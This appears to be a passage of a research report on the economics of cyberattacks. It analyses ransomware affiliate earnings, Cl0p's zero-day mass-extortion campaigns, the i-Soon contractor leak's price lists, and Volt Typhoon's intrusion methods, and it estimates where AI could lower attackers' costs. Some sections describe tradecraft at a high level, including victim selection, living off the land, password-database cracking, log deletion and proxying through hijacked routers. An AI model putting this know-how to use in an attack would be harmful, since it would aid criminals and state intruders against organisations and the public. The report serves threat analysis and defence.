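| GuidePoint's clients, third quarter of 2026 | 20.7% | $33,100 |
| Chainalysis estimate for 2025 | 28.8% | $46,100 |
| Sophos survey, victims with encrypted data | 48% | $76,800 |

The 54.1% figure is not a rate per victim, so putting it into the same formula does not show how much affiliates could once spend per intrusion. The result would be $86,560, almost five times what they can spend now.

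A ransom of $200,000 is also far more than most of LockBit's victims paid. One paid about $2 million, but every other payment Trellix lists was $60,000 or less, and the median was about $14,400. If 11.5% of victims pay the median ransom, the affiliate can spend only $1,300 per victim, and a single login at RAMP's average price would cost several times that.

If the engineering firm could pay at most $60,000, an attack on it would have to cost less than $5,520 to be profitable. The hypothetical ransomware crew in the previous section spent $22,500 per target, so it could not have made money at these rates. Real affiliates must either spend much less than that or often lose money. Of the 54 who built ransomware on the panel, 44 earned nothing during those four months.

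Results varied greatly even among the ten who were paid. Trellix lists 14 victims for an affiliate called Christopher, most of them in Taiwan. Eight of them paid, and his share averaged about $14,000 per victim, counting those who refused. Swan, who made the highest demands, got money from only two of 12 victims but earned more than $130,000 per victim, nearly all of it from the $2 million payment. JamesCraig had 11 victims and received one payment of about $1,600, which works out at little more than $100 per victim. He would have lost money if he had bought access at even the lowest average price.

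These differences come mostly from the size of the ransom and the choice of victim. The median ransom among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026 was $150,000. An affiliate of The Gentlemen who keeps 90% of that amount could spend about $15,500 per victim at the same 11.5% payment rate, about twelve times what the typical LockBit ransom allows.

### Cheap phases and skilled work

An affiliate can cheaply buy both ransomware and access to an ordinary victim. If access to the engineering firm costs $1,000 and the whole attack costs $5,520, an AI model that made access free would save the affiliate 18%. The affiliate pays $777 once for the ransomware, plus a share of any ransom. The core group's costs may also be modest. The Gentlemen's administrator said he built the group's panel in three days with AI coding help, although he had to understand and correct the code.

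The work inside the network is harder to buy. Coveware found lateral movement in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, and says people typing commands carried out these intrusions. Attackers can buy administrator access, which saves some of this labour, but someone still has to find the backups, get past the security tools and decide what to encrypt.

The panel provides weaker evidence that this takes skill. Only 156 of LockBit's 1,183 builds led to a compromised victim, which Gray and colleagues blame on a shortage of capable affiliates. But affiliates often made several builds for the same victim, so the failure rate per victim was probably lower than the rate per build.

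The 80/20 split is a poor measure of how an attack's costs divide between intrusion and software, because the affiliate's 80% also has to cover attacks on victims who refuse to pay. The split also depends on competition between groups. The Gentlemen offered 90% to attract affiliates, and nothing suggests that intrusions had become more expensive relative to software.

Choosing victims well also takes judgement. KELA found one member of The Gentlemen telling another that a utility with $20 million in revenue can be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million, if stopping its work creates more pressure. Members also considered the value of the data and how likely they were to gain administrator rights. The Gentlemen studied the Black Basta chats as a guide, and screenshots from those chats show Black Basta's members checking a company's revenue before going further. Black Basta's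 members also rejected generic phishing templates in favour of short messages that sounded as if they came from a colleague.

LockBit's affiliates were often less careful. Trellix writes that demands were typically 10% of a victim's annual revenue, but in its own list, most demands to companies with at least $1 million in revenue were 3% or less. Christopher entered a revenue of exactly $10 million for all 14 of his victims, which looks like a placeholder, yet he was paid more often than any other affiliate with more than a few victims. Affiliates therefore do not seem to need detailed research into a company's finances to get paid, though it may help them find the few victims who can pay millions.

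Using stolen data also takes labour. The Gentlemen stole an internal document from a British software consultancy and used it to attack one of the consultancy's clients in Turkey, which required someone to notice that the document was useful. Check Point Research found that members had discussed using a language model to sort through stolen data but had apparently not managed it.

This pattern can reverse for the victims who pay the most. The Silent Ransom group steals files from law firms and threatens to publish them. According to Coveware, its members phone employees while posing as IT support, and have walked into offices to get at a computer. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior partners that they and their laptops are "the entire attack chain". Such a group needs little lateral movement, and most of its labour probably goes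 into researching and deceiving one person. Its victims' large payments helped raise Coveware's average ransom payment for the quarter to $1.88 million, while the median was $150,000.

The value of a skilled negotiator is less clear. On the LockBit panel, 63 of the 81 victims who discussed a ransom did not pay. Better negotiators might have persuaded some of them, but many may have had good backups or no money. The experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* thought such factors matter more than the attacker's skill. Christopher's results fit either view, since he asked for modest sums and gave discounts of up to two thirds.

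## Case reports of mass exploitation

Cl0p (also written Clop), a criminal group active since 2019, attacks hundreds of organisations at once, whereas LockBit's affiliates attacked them one at a time. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* describes its method. The group buys an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, in a product that many organisations use to store or exchange files. It steals data from as many of them as it can before anyone notices, without encrypting anything, then demands money from each for not publishing the data. Most of the evidence on these campaigns comes from companies that investigated the thefts, counted the victims or advised them.

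### Two years of testing, two days of theft

MOVEit Transfer is a program that organisations use to send large files securely. After Cl0p's attack on its users in 2023, the investigations firm Kroll searched its clients' old server logs for earlier signs of the same activity. Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) gives this sequence:

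- 6–18 July 2021: the attackers tried the flaw on some servers, apparently by hand.
- 27 April 2022: they ran the same test for about two hours, now with an automated tool that reached two organisations within 24 seconds.
- 15–16 May 2023: they repeated it on a much larger scale, for 20 hours.
- 22 May 2023: they made a last check, which took less than 22 minutes.
- 27–28 May 2023: they stole data from MOVEit servers during an American holiday weekend.

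In the tests, the attackers retrieved a number that identifies the organisation using the server, so they could identify many of their victims before stealing their data. A Kroll investigator quoted in Urgent Communications' *Cl0P gang sat on exploit for MOVEit flaw for nearly two years* compared the tests to turning a doorknob and walking away, knowing that the door would open later.

Kroll believes that Cl0p already had a working MOVEit exploit when it attacked users of a similar product, GoAnywhere, in early 2023, and that it chose to run the two campaigns one after the other. It may have done so because a small group could not deal with two sets of victims at once. Waiting took almost no labour, but MOVEit's maker could have found and fixed the flaw at any point.

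The extortion took much longer than the theft. In the first week of June, Cl0p claimed responsibility on its website, told MOVEit users to email it, and threatened to name those who did not. It also said it had deleted everything taken from governments and police services. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* notes that Cl0p nevertheless listed the British and Irish communications regulators as victims on 17 July. The group may have been lying or may not have known what it had. In mid-August, 11 weeks after the theft, it leaked nearly a terabyte of files from 16 victims, according to figures from the firm Resecurity reported by SecurityWeek.

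### Counting the victims and the money

Emsisoft, a security company, counted 2,773 affected organisations and 95.8 million affected people by 28 June 2024. It used breach notices to American states, company filings, other public statements and Cl0p's own website. Some people are counted more than once because several organisations lost their data. Many of the organisations were affected through a supplier, or a supplier's subcontractor, that ran MOVEit. Emsisoft writes of hundreds of MOVEit installations, fewer than the number of affected organisations, so breaking into one server often gave Cl0p several victims to threaten.

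Early counts were far too low. In August 2023 Emsisoft counted 597 organisations and 39.7 million people, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported similar figures from a German specialist, Bert Kondruss. The number of organisations more than quadrupled over the next 11 months, so a low early count for a newer campaign is weak evidence that it was small.

The usual estimate of Cl0p's takings, $75 million to $100 million, comes from Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023). Coveware made the forecast in July 2023, while the extortion was still going on, and did not explain how it calculated the sum. It said the money would come from "just a small handful of victims", who paid several times the average ransom of $740,144.

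Coveware's later figures are only roughly consistent with this. It now estimates that about 2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000 affected organisations paid, or 50 to 75. If they paid $75 million to $100 million in total, the average payment was $1 million to $2 million, less than three times the average ransom. The total was probably in the tens of millions of dollars, but the exact range is very uncertain.

### Five campaigns, fewer and fewer payers

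Coveware has compared MOVEit with four other Cl0p campaigns. The last column below multiplies its estimates.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |
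| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | No count given | Among the lowest | Unknown |

MOVEit affected roughly 20 times as many organisations as GoAnywhere, but probably only two or three times as many paid. Counting victims therefore greatly overstates how much more a bigger campaign earns.

Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, so they had less reason to talk to the group. The data stolen from Cleo's software was not very sensitive. Neither fact explains why hardly any victims paid after the thefts from Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to run much of their business. Those victims mostly could not tell what they had lost, and the data was often sensitive. However, companies doubt criminals' promises of silence, and Coveware points out that a victim who pays still has to notify regulators and may still face lawsuits.

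These rates cover only Coveware's own cases, so they miss any organisation that paid quietly without its help. Coveware's data is also less clear about data theft in general than about mass campaigns. In the last quarter of 2025, about 25% of its clients who faced only data theft paid, compared with about 20% of all clients, but the rate for data theft alone later fell to 15%.

The Oracle campaign followed the MOVEit pattern, but more slowly. *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign* (Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues at Google, 2025) dates the first exploitation to 9 August at the latest and reports suspicious activity from 10 July. The extortion emails began on 29 September. They came from hundreds or even thousands of hijacked accounts, and the attackers had probably bought the passwords on criminal forums.

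Google did not formally attribute the attack to a known group, although the emails used Cl0p's contact addresses. The security company CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the group behind Cl0p was involved, but cannot rule out that others exploited the same flaw.

### A smaller target in 2026

In June 2026 the software company PTC disclosed a flaw in Windchill, which manufacturers use to store product designs. According to Censys' *A Chill in the Air*, attackers had probably been exploiting the flaw since early that month, and victims began receiving emails from Cl0p on 20 July. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found fewer than 100 Windchill servers that outsiders could reach. It puts the number at over 2,000 for MOVEit and over 2,700 for Oracle E-Business Suite at the time of the campaigns against them.

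In August, Reuters reported that Cl0p claimed to have stolen data from nearly 50 companies, including Shell and Philips (*Hacking group claims mass data theft from Shell, Philips, GE, Fiserv*, 2026). Kovacs counted more than 40 names on the group's site (*Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign*, 2026). If the claims are true, the group got data from at least one company for every two exposed servers.

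With so few victims, the fixed cost per victim is much higher. A $500,000 exploit costs $200 per organisation if it reaches 2,500 organisations and $10,000 if it reaches 50. Cl0p may have accepted this because engineering designs are valuable, or it may have got the exploit cheaply. If AI cut the price of exploits by 90%, the cost per organisation would fall to $20 in a campaign the size of MOVEit and to $1,000 in one the size of Windchill. The saving per victim is largest for software with few users, where Carlini and colleagues expected AI to open up new targets.

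### Skipping the weeks inside the network

Coveware's 2023 analysis ranks types of extortion by how much work they take. Encryption ranks highest because it needs skilled labour inside the network. Its example of an expensive attack is a $500,000 zero-day followed by four weeks of manual work against one victim.

Cl0p avoids almost all of those four weeks. A file-transfer server is reachable from the internet and already holds the data worth stealing, so, as Ukhanov and colleagues note, the attackers need not spend time on lateral movement. Kroll's *MOVEit Vulnerability Investigations Uncover Additional Exfiltration Method* (2023) found that in the vast majority of its cases the attackers exfiltrated the files with MOVEit itself, so they needed little other software.

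Cl0p writes special software for each product. In *Clop Returns with Custom Implant in Mass-Extortion Campaign*, Dilgen and Short examined the program that Cl0p very probably left on Windchill servers. Its developers knew how Windchill organises its database, and the program could list the stored files with their names and sizes, so the attackers could choose what to steal without searching each server by hand. Cl0p also used custom tools against Accellion and MOVEit. Writing these tools adds to the fixed cost of each campaign, because a tool built around one product's database is of little use on another.

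The Windchill program could also recover passwords and load further software, so Cl0p could use it to spread through a network or encrypt files later. Dilgen and Short think such follow-up attacks are likely against victims who refuse to pay. But Hive Pro's *Cl0p-Linked Actors Exploit PTC Windchill and FlexPLM in Data Theft Campaign* says no one had reported any encryption as of about 12 August, when Cl0p began naming victims publicly.

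After the theft, the attackers have to match files to their owners, find the right people to threaten, and negotiate. In the Oracle campaign, they sent several victims genuine lists of their own files. The long gaps between theft and extortion, about seven weeks for Oracle, are only weak evidence that this takes a lot of work, because the attackers may have spent part of that time stealing more data or waiting.

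Cl0p also limits this work. It identified MOVEit users before the theft, its Windchill tool made the inventory automatically, and its public notice in June 2023 left it to victims to get in touch. Very few tried to negotiate. A handful of people could probably manage 75 negotiations over a summer.

If ten people spent six months processing the stolen data and dealing with victims, at $50,000 a year each, their labour would cost $250,000. An exploit that cost $500,000 would then make up two thirds of the total, and one that cost $100,000 would make up less than a third. The published cases do not show which phase costs more, so they do not show whether Cl0p would gain more from an AI model that finds flaws or from one that sorts files and writes to victims.

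### What the flaws cost, and the failures nobody saw

No public source gives a price for the MOVEit exploit or shows whether Cl0p bought it or found the flaw itself. Kroll's logs are consistent with either, since a buyer would also test an exploit. Coveware mentions an unattributed report that the exploit used in the Accellion campaign had sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Q2 Ransom Payment Amounts Decline as Ransomware Becomes a National Security Priority* (2021) said that some groups had begun to buy more expensive tools, including single zero-days, and named Cl0p among the first buyers. The $500,000 figure in Coveware's later analysis is only illustrative.

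Even $500,000 would be less than 1% of what Cl0p is thought to have earned from MOVEit. A LockBit affiliate paid only $777 to join, but a group that has had one successful campaign can easily afford $500,000.

Failed attempts could make Cl0p's campaigns less profitable on average. In July 2021 the internet address that Cl0p used to test MOVEit was also used in attempts on another file-transfer product, SolarWinds Serv-U, according to earlier reporting that Kroll cites. Coveware does not count Serv-U among the five campaigns. Investigators found the early MOVEit tests only because the mass theft led them to read two-year-old logs. If MOVEit's maker had fixed the flaw in 2022, probably no one would have looked. If Cl0p has to buy four exploits at $500,000 each for every campaign it carries out, it spends $2 million on exploits per campaign. At that price, MOVEit would still have been very profitable,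 but Cleo would probably have lost money.

An exploit can also lose its value because another group has it. *ShinyHunters Claim Hack of Rival Ransomware Gang Clop* (Palmer, 2026) describes a feud between Cl0p and the extortion group ShinyHunters that began with competing claims to the Oracle flaws. Both groups used one of the flaws to steal data. In September 2026 ShinyHunters defaced Cl0p's leak site and claimed to have taken private keys, server data and login records. If ShinyHunters publishes this material, it may show how many people worked on a campaign and for how long, though not necessarily what the exploits cost.

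### Between a spy and an affiliate

Until it steals data, Cl0p operates much like an intelligence service. Markovic (2026) reports in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* that a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited an unknown flaw in VMware vCenter, a program for managing virtual servers, for months before its maker fixed it. Cl0p tested its MOVEit exploit quietly and kept it for almost two years. Both groups need flaws that defenders don't know about, and an exploit loses most of its value when someone discovers it.

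Spies and Cl0p act differently once they have the data. A spy usually wants to keep the access and has no reason to tell the victim, but Cl0p has to tell the victim to get paid, and its emails soon lead investigators to the flaw. Cl0p therefore gains little from access that lasts for years and a lot from robbing hundreds of servers in one weekend. A spy also has to find the document that answers a question, while an extortionist only has to convince the owner that publication would hurt, and a list of file names may be enough for that.

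Cl0p also differs from an affiliate, which spends days or weeks inside one company and gains leverage by stopping its work. Cl0p's victims can keep working, so they can more easily refuse to pay. Coveware expects some extortion groups to go back to encryption for this reason. If Cl0p did, it would need people to spend weeks working inside each network, which its campaigns have so far avoided.

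## Contractor leaks and indictments: the price of state espionage

Intelligence services keep their budgets secret, but some buy intrusions from private companies, whose contracts and price lists can leak. Most of the public evidence concerns one Chinese company, i-Soon, also known as Anxun. In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 570 of its internal files on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The files include chats, staff lists, product lists and records of contracts.

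Researchers generally accept the files as genuine. HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* found no sign of tampering but could not rule it out. It also warns that sales brochures may exaggerate.

The other main source is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, which became public in March 2025. It charges eight people who worked for i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Its contents are allegations, not court findings.

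### What i-Soon sold

Prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and charged them $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. The company allegedly charged extra to analyze the stolen data, but the indictment gives no amount. HarfangLab found that i-Soon's sales material also lists analysis separately, as one of three levels of service: access to a network, a copy of its data, and "intelligence production", meaning reports, briefing notes and selected documents.

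The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024) and The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China's commercial hacking industry* give some of the other prices in the leaked files. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, examined the product lists in *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024).

| What i-Soon sold | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One hacked email inbox | $10,000–75,000 | U.S. Department of Justice |
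| Data from Vietnam's economy ministry | $55,000 | The Record |
| System for taking data from iPhones | $25,000 | The Day |
| System for monitoring and steering discussion on Twitter | $55,600 | The Day |
| Software products in general | ¥30,000–800,000 (about €3,500–103,000) | BfV |
| Contracts with police | $1,400–800,000 | The Day |
| Analysis of stolen data | Extra fee, amount unknown | U.S. Department of Justice |

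A single inbox could cost more than the data from a whole ministry, so the price seems to have depended more on what the customer wanted to know than on the amount of data. For example, the Ministry of State Security was interested in inboxes at Taiwan's foreign ministry because they contained correspondence with the US State Department.

### Why these prices are not costs

The price of an inbox has to cover the hacker's labour, failed attempts, sales work, subcontractors and profit. According to The Day, many of i-Soon's hackers earned less than $1,000 a month, so even the lowest price for an inbox would pay one of them for ten months. Rodriguez and colleagues valued a year of expert work at $500,000, more than 40 times what those hackers earned, so their method would greatly overstate what i-Soon spent on labour.

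Failed attacks could use up a lot of that labour. In October 2017 i-Soon's staff sent phishing emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but the attack failed. Under the company's phishing rules, staff were not to send messages in batches and had to chat with a target before sending a link, so every target took individual work. If the customer paid only for successful hacks, i-Soon bore the cost of the failed ones.

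i-Soon also stole data without an order and then looked for a buyer. This put it in a similar position to a ransomware affiliate, who earns nothing if the victim refuses to pay. When it claimed in December 2021 to have entered the internal network of the Tibetan government in exile, it found an interested customer in 37 minutes. But a customer who was offered material about NATO's secretary general did not want it, and an employee who was running low on money suggested lowering the price. The BfV concluded from the chats that stolen data was hard to sell.

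i-Soon's revenue is difficult to reconcile with its wages. Prosecutors put its 2021 revenue at tens of millions of dollars, and it had over 100 employees at times. Revenue of $20 million and a staff of 100 would mean $200,000 per employee, while a hacker paid $1,000 a month cost $12,000 a year. Yet i-Soon was late in paying about $140,000 to another contractor, Chengdu 404.

Much of i-Soon's revenue may have gone to subcontractors, sales staff and the owners. HarfangLab found that two of the company's three subsidiaries consisted mostly of sales and technical support. In a chat quoted by Mizzima (2024), an employee complained that the boss had bought a car worth over a million yuan ($139,000) instead of giving the team a raise. The revenue could also include legitimate security work, so it is a poor guide to what the hacking cost.

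### How typical is i-Soon?

i-Soon fits badly with the common view that state espionage depends on expensive tools. HarfangLab calls its methods crude. The company got in mainly by phishing, and its automated attack platform was probably a collection of free tools with an easier interface. It advertised an arsenal of zero-days, but HarfangLab found almost no exploits in its catalogue. In one chat, executives discussed flaws that the Ministry of Public Security passed on to some provinces, and decided to wait until someone else had turned them into reliable exploits.

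But most of the contracts in the leak are with the police. Dakota Cary of SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, told The Record that the police are less likely to have their own hackers. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* describes a company competing for low-value contracts. An intelligence service's own teams may attack harder targets, pay for better exploits and employ more people who know the countries they spy on, so i-Soon's prices can't be used to estimate what those teams spend.

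Other contractors have better tools. In August 2026 American authorities seized web domains belonging to QTFY, a group that operated through a company in Nanjing. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) reports that QTFY used several zero-days in September 2024 to enter three national laboratories and other organisations. Its scanning system, QScan, contained more than 200 exploits and processed over two million scanning and attack tasks in one day. A second system hid where the attacks came from.

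QTFY used these systems itself and sold access to other hackers, according to an account of the FBI's affidavit by the news site The Bureau. Lumen, a network company that helped with the investigation, compares this type of supplier to a military quartermaster. Sharing the systems spreads the fixed cost of reconnaissance and concealment over many operations. The affidavit also records a few small purchases, such as the registration of two of the seized domains for $85.70 and $43.83.

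A more recent leak may show what a contractor buys in bulk. In August 2026 someone offered files supposedly stolen from Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company under American and European sanctions. KELA's *Alleged Integrity Technology Group Data Leak* (2026) examined samples, which nobody has authenticated. One lists 7,000 internet addresses that look like home connections, 2,700 cloud-based phones and 6,500 Facebook accounts, delivered under a single contract. Another shows that an army unit reviewed the price of a training platform and cut it from 5.90 million to 5.54 million yuan. If the documents are real, at least some military customers check contractors' prices, which would leave contractors less room for profit.

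### From stolen files to intelligence

A stolen inbox is of little use until someone finds what matters in it, and counts of intrusions leave this work out.

Moving and storing the data is probably the cheapest part. One i-Soon spreadsheet lists 3 terabytes of call records from a South Korean telephone company, 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road maps and 95.2 gigabytes of Indian immigration data. The call records would fit on one hard disk and take less than three days to transfer at 100 megabits per second. This takes little labour, though a large transfer could alert the victim.

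Totals of stolen data can also include the same files twice. TechRadar's *Data breach at mysterious Chinese firm reveals state-owned cyber weapons* reports 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data in a later leak from Knownsec, another contractor. This is so close to i-Soon's figure that both companies may have held the same data.

The labour needed to search data depends on its type. Call records are a table, so an analyst can look up one phone number and see whom its owner called, when and from where, without reading anything else. Emails take more work. i-Soon sold a platform that made stolen mail searchable, mapped who wrote to whom, looked for words such as "password" and sorted messages with machine learning. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026), based on 65 of the company's documents, describes a similar Knownsec product that copies entire mailboxes and alerts the operator when chosen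 keywords appear.

i-Soon's hackers then needed to understand material in many languages, since their targets included Thailand, South Korea, Turkey and Peru. Their own leak shows how cheap translation has become. SentinelOne notes that machine translation allowed many more analysts to go through the Chinese files quickly, but that it still takes expertise to understand how the organisations in them are related. Machine translation has probably reduced the cost of reading stolen files more than the cost of judging them.

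Which stolen material is relevant depends on what the customer wants to know. After i-Soon stole emails from the New York State Assembly, its staff tried to interest intelligence officers in one that members of a religious organisation banned in China had sent to a legislator. Somebody had to find that email and know why it would appeal to the officers. The staff did not always judge this well, and The Day reports that customers were regularly unimpressed with what they received.

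The finished report can be as simple as a spreadsheet. In September 2017 a police officer wanted help locating dissidents inside China. i-Soon had already breached the website of a New York newspaper critical of the Communist Party, so it sold the police a spreadsheet of Chinese internet addresses that had visited the site. Stolen data can become useful when a new request comes in, so an agency has a reason to keep data that nobody wants yet and search it again later.

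Reports and samples also lead to new thefts. When i-Soon offered access to inboxes at a large American religious organisation, at least one ministry or bureau sent further instructions. An agency that cannot sort the data it already has will find it harder to choose its next target well.

HarfangLab concludes that i-Soon's main difficulty was processing data rather than breaking in, arguing that nobody builds such platforms unless they have more data than analysts can read. Other contractors also invested in data processing. Knownsec had a data division, and Chengdu 404, which sold data analytics, had a manager for "Big Data Development", according to an earlier U.S. Department of Justice indictment.

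The evidence supports the view that sorting data was a substantial cost, but not that it was the largest one. i-Soon could not develop exploits, so its catalogue had to offer something else, and HarfangLab suggests that other suppliers may already have met the demand for hacking tools. i-Soon also repeatedly failed to get data from government agencies, so breaking in was a problem too.

The leak contains few of the staffing figures that would help settle this. In the presentation that the BfV describes, i-Soon claimed to have more than 70 people in five hacking teams, with one team for security research, three for intrusions and one for support. The presentation shows no separate team of analysts, although the company sold "intelligence services". Its other staff may have done the analysis, or the customers may have done most of it.

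### A million documents

Suppose a spy copies everything from the engineering firm with 150 employees. The Enron dataset that Carlini and colleagues searched has half a million emails from the same number of people. If the firm has about as many emails, plus several hundred thousand drawings and other files, the spy could have about a million documents.

Reading them at one minute each takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight to ten years of full-time work for one person. This costs about $100,000 at the pay of i-Soon's hackers and more than $4 million at a salary of $500,000 a year. These figures assume that the reader knows the language and can recognise an important drawing within a minute.

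A single inbox is much easier to read. One person can read 3,300 emails, the average for an Enron inbox, in 55 hours, which would cost about $330 at i-Soon's rates. A police bureau that wants one dissident's emails therefore hardly needs to filter them.

Lasting access creates more work every day. If each of the firm's 150 employees receives 50 emails a day, reading the new mail at one minute per email takes 125 hours daily, or about 16 full-time readers. Maintaining the access takes additional labour.

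If software discards 99% of the million documents, the remaining 10,000 take 167 hours to read, about a month's work for one person. That saves 16,500 hours. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that state hackers have begun to use AI for this kind of work.

The filter may discard useful documents. If 100 of the million are useful and the filter keeps 90 of them, the spy loses ten and is unlikely to find out. Someone reading the discarded documents at random would need about 1,500 hours to find the first useful one, after going through about 90,000. Even if the filter had lost half of the useful documents, finding the first would take about 320 hours on average, nearly twice as long as reading everything the filter kept.

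How much this matters depends on what the spy needs. Someone who wants a general picture of the firm's work can manage without ten documents. But if only one drawing shows how to stop the pumps, a filter that misses one useful document in ten has a 10% chance of missing it and making the whole theft worthless. If the intrusion took 3,000 hours, the expected waste is 300 hours, far less than the 16,500 hours saved. The filter is still a bad choice if missing the drawing would hurt the agency more than the saved labour helps it, for example because the agency will not get a second chance to steal it.

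Few agencies could spend eight years reading one firm's files. Without the filter, an agency would more realistically read 10,000 documents chosen at random and find one useful document on average, compared with 90 using the filter. Better filtering gives such an agency more intelligence from the same staff, but may not reduce its spending.

The share of labour that goes into reading also depends on how many of the stolen documents analysts read. With a 3,000-hour intrusion, reading makes up 85% of the total labour if they read all million documents, but 5% if they read only the 10,000 that a filter keeps. An AI model that took over all the analysts' reading would save most of the labour in the first case and very little in the second.

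## Government advisories on long-term state intrusions

Some state hackers stay in a network for years and take very few documents, so they have little to read. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States and its allies say works for the Chinese state. Most of what governments have published about its methods is in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The Department of Energy, two other American agencies and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-signed it.

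The American agencies had investigated break-ins at several organisations that run critical infrastructure, mostly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. The victims were on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam. Some were small organisations with weak security that provided critical services to larger organisations or important locations. The agencies found signs that the group had held access to some networks for at least five years.

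### Sabotage, espionage or both

The agencies judged "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself. They thought it wanted to be able to reach and disrupt operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumping water, in a crisis or war. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion about communications infrastructure in May 2023, but with only medium confidence.

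The agencies based this judgement on the group's choice of targets and on what it did after getting in. Once it had working passwords, it did little except study the network. The material it collected, such as diagrams of control systems and switchgear, would mainly help someone cause physical disruption. It also tested whether it could log in to control equipment, and in one case it reached a control system. The agencies reported no disruption.

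Later evidence suggests that the group also does ordinary espionage. Mike Horka, who studies it at Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, says in *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) that the group had stolen documents about military operations. He thinks its aim is "a combination of the two".

An intruder's aim affects the resources an operation needs, because a spy can leave after copying the documents, whereas an intruder preparing for a war has to keep the access until the war starts. The access may be valuable even if there is no war. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that China's hacking also gives it leverage in peacetime.

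### What is cheap and what is expensive

The agencies published no figures for money or hours, so the cost of each phase is an inference from the group's behaviour.

Before breaking in, Volt Typhoon studied each organisation's network layout, security measures, normal user behaviour and key IT staff. Some of this takes little effort, because public search engines list equipment that outsiders can reach over the internet. Learning how one organisation works takes much more of a person's time, and little of what they learn helps against the next victim. The agencies think the group probably used this knowledge to stay hidden. In some cases, for example, it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside the victim's working hours.

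The group usually got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and other internet-facing network equipment. It often used public exploits for known flaws, which cost almost nothing. In one case it probably entered through an unpatched firewall and found a login stored there that gave administrator access to the whole network. Entry becomes expensive when the victim has patched all known flaws, because the group then needs a zero-day. The agencies said it was also good at finding and exploiting zero-days.

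The group kept its access mainly by using real accounts. It copied the database where a Windows network stores its users' scrambled passwords, and probably cracked the passwords on its own computers. Cracking takes computing power, but the victim cannot see it, and one copy of the database can give access to most of the network.

Stolen passwords stop working when people change them, so the group had to come back for new ones. It probably copied the password database from three of one victim's servers over four years, and it copied another victim's database twice in nine months. Each visit may have been short, but it gave the victim another chance to notice the intrusion.

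The group spread slowly towards equipment worth disrupting. At one water utility described in the advisory, it logged in with an administrator's account and reached four servers over nine months. One of them, next to the control equipment, held saved connection settings that may have given the group access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. However, the group may have been active for only a few days of those nine months.

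Finally, the group hid where its connections came from by sending them through rented servers and hijacked routers in homes and small offices. Many of the routers were so old that their makers no longer fixed their flaws, which made them easy to take over. Keeping enough of them is harder, because owners replace old routers and the authorities sometimes clean up thousands at once.

### Living off the land

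Inside a victim's network, Volt Typhoon rarely used malware. Its members typed commands by hand and mostly used programs that were already there, a method known as living off the land. They also used some free tools, including a well-known program for stealing passwords. On the same day as the advisory, CISA (2024) and its partners published a separate guide to detecting living off the land.

Attackers who live off the land don't have to write malware, and they leave defenders little to search for. When investigators find new malware, they can publish its distinguishing features so that every other victim can look for them. The agencies wrote that such signs were generally lacking for Volt Typhoon. Defenders instead have to notice unusual activity on a real administrator's account, and many organisations have no record of normal activity to compare it with.

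However, the method takes more work on each victim. An intruder who uses the victim's own tools has to learn which ones are there and how the administrators normally use them, whereas malware can repeat the same steps everywhere. The agencies cite industry reports that the group's members sometimes adjusted a command and repeated it several times, as if experimenting. The group also deleted selected log entries, so its members had to know which ones would expose them. In the break-even formula, living off the land lowers the fixed cost *F* and raises the marginal cost *m*.

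Volt Typhoon seems to have put a lot of effort into stealth and persistence but little into malware, and it put much of its effort into getting to know each target. The common summary, that states spend on tools, stealth and persistence, is therefore only partly right about this group. An AI model that could work out from logs and documents how an organisation's network is run might have saved the group a great deal of work, while one that wrote excellent malware would have saved it little.

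The group's tools may still have taken more work than the advisory suggests. Incident investigators see an attack from the victim's side, so they would not see months spent looking for a zero-day or building software to manage the hijacked routers.

### The intrusions nobody found

Investigators can also describe only discovered intrusions, and careless intruders are easier to discover. Suppose half of all intruders are careful and have a 1% chance of being discovered each month, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. After a year, victims will have discovered 11% of the careful intruders and 72% of the careless ones. About six in seven known cases will involve careless intruders, so an average over known cases will understate how much intruders spend on stealth.

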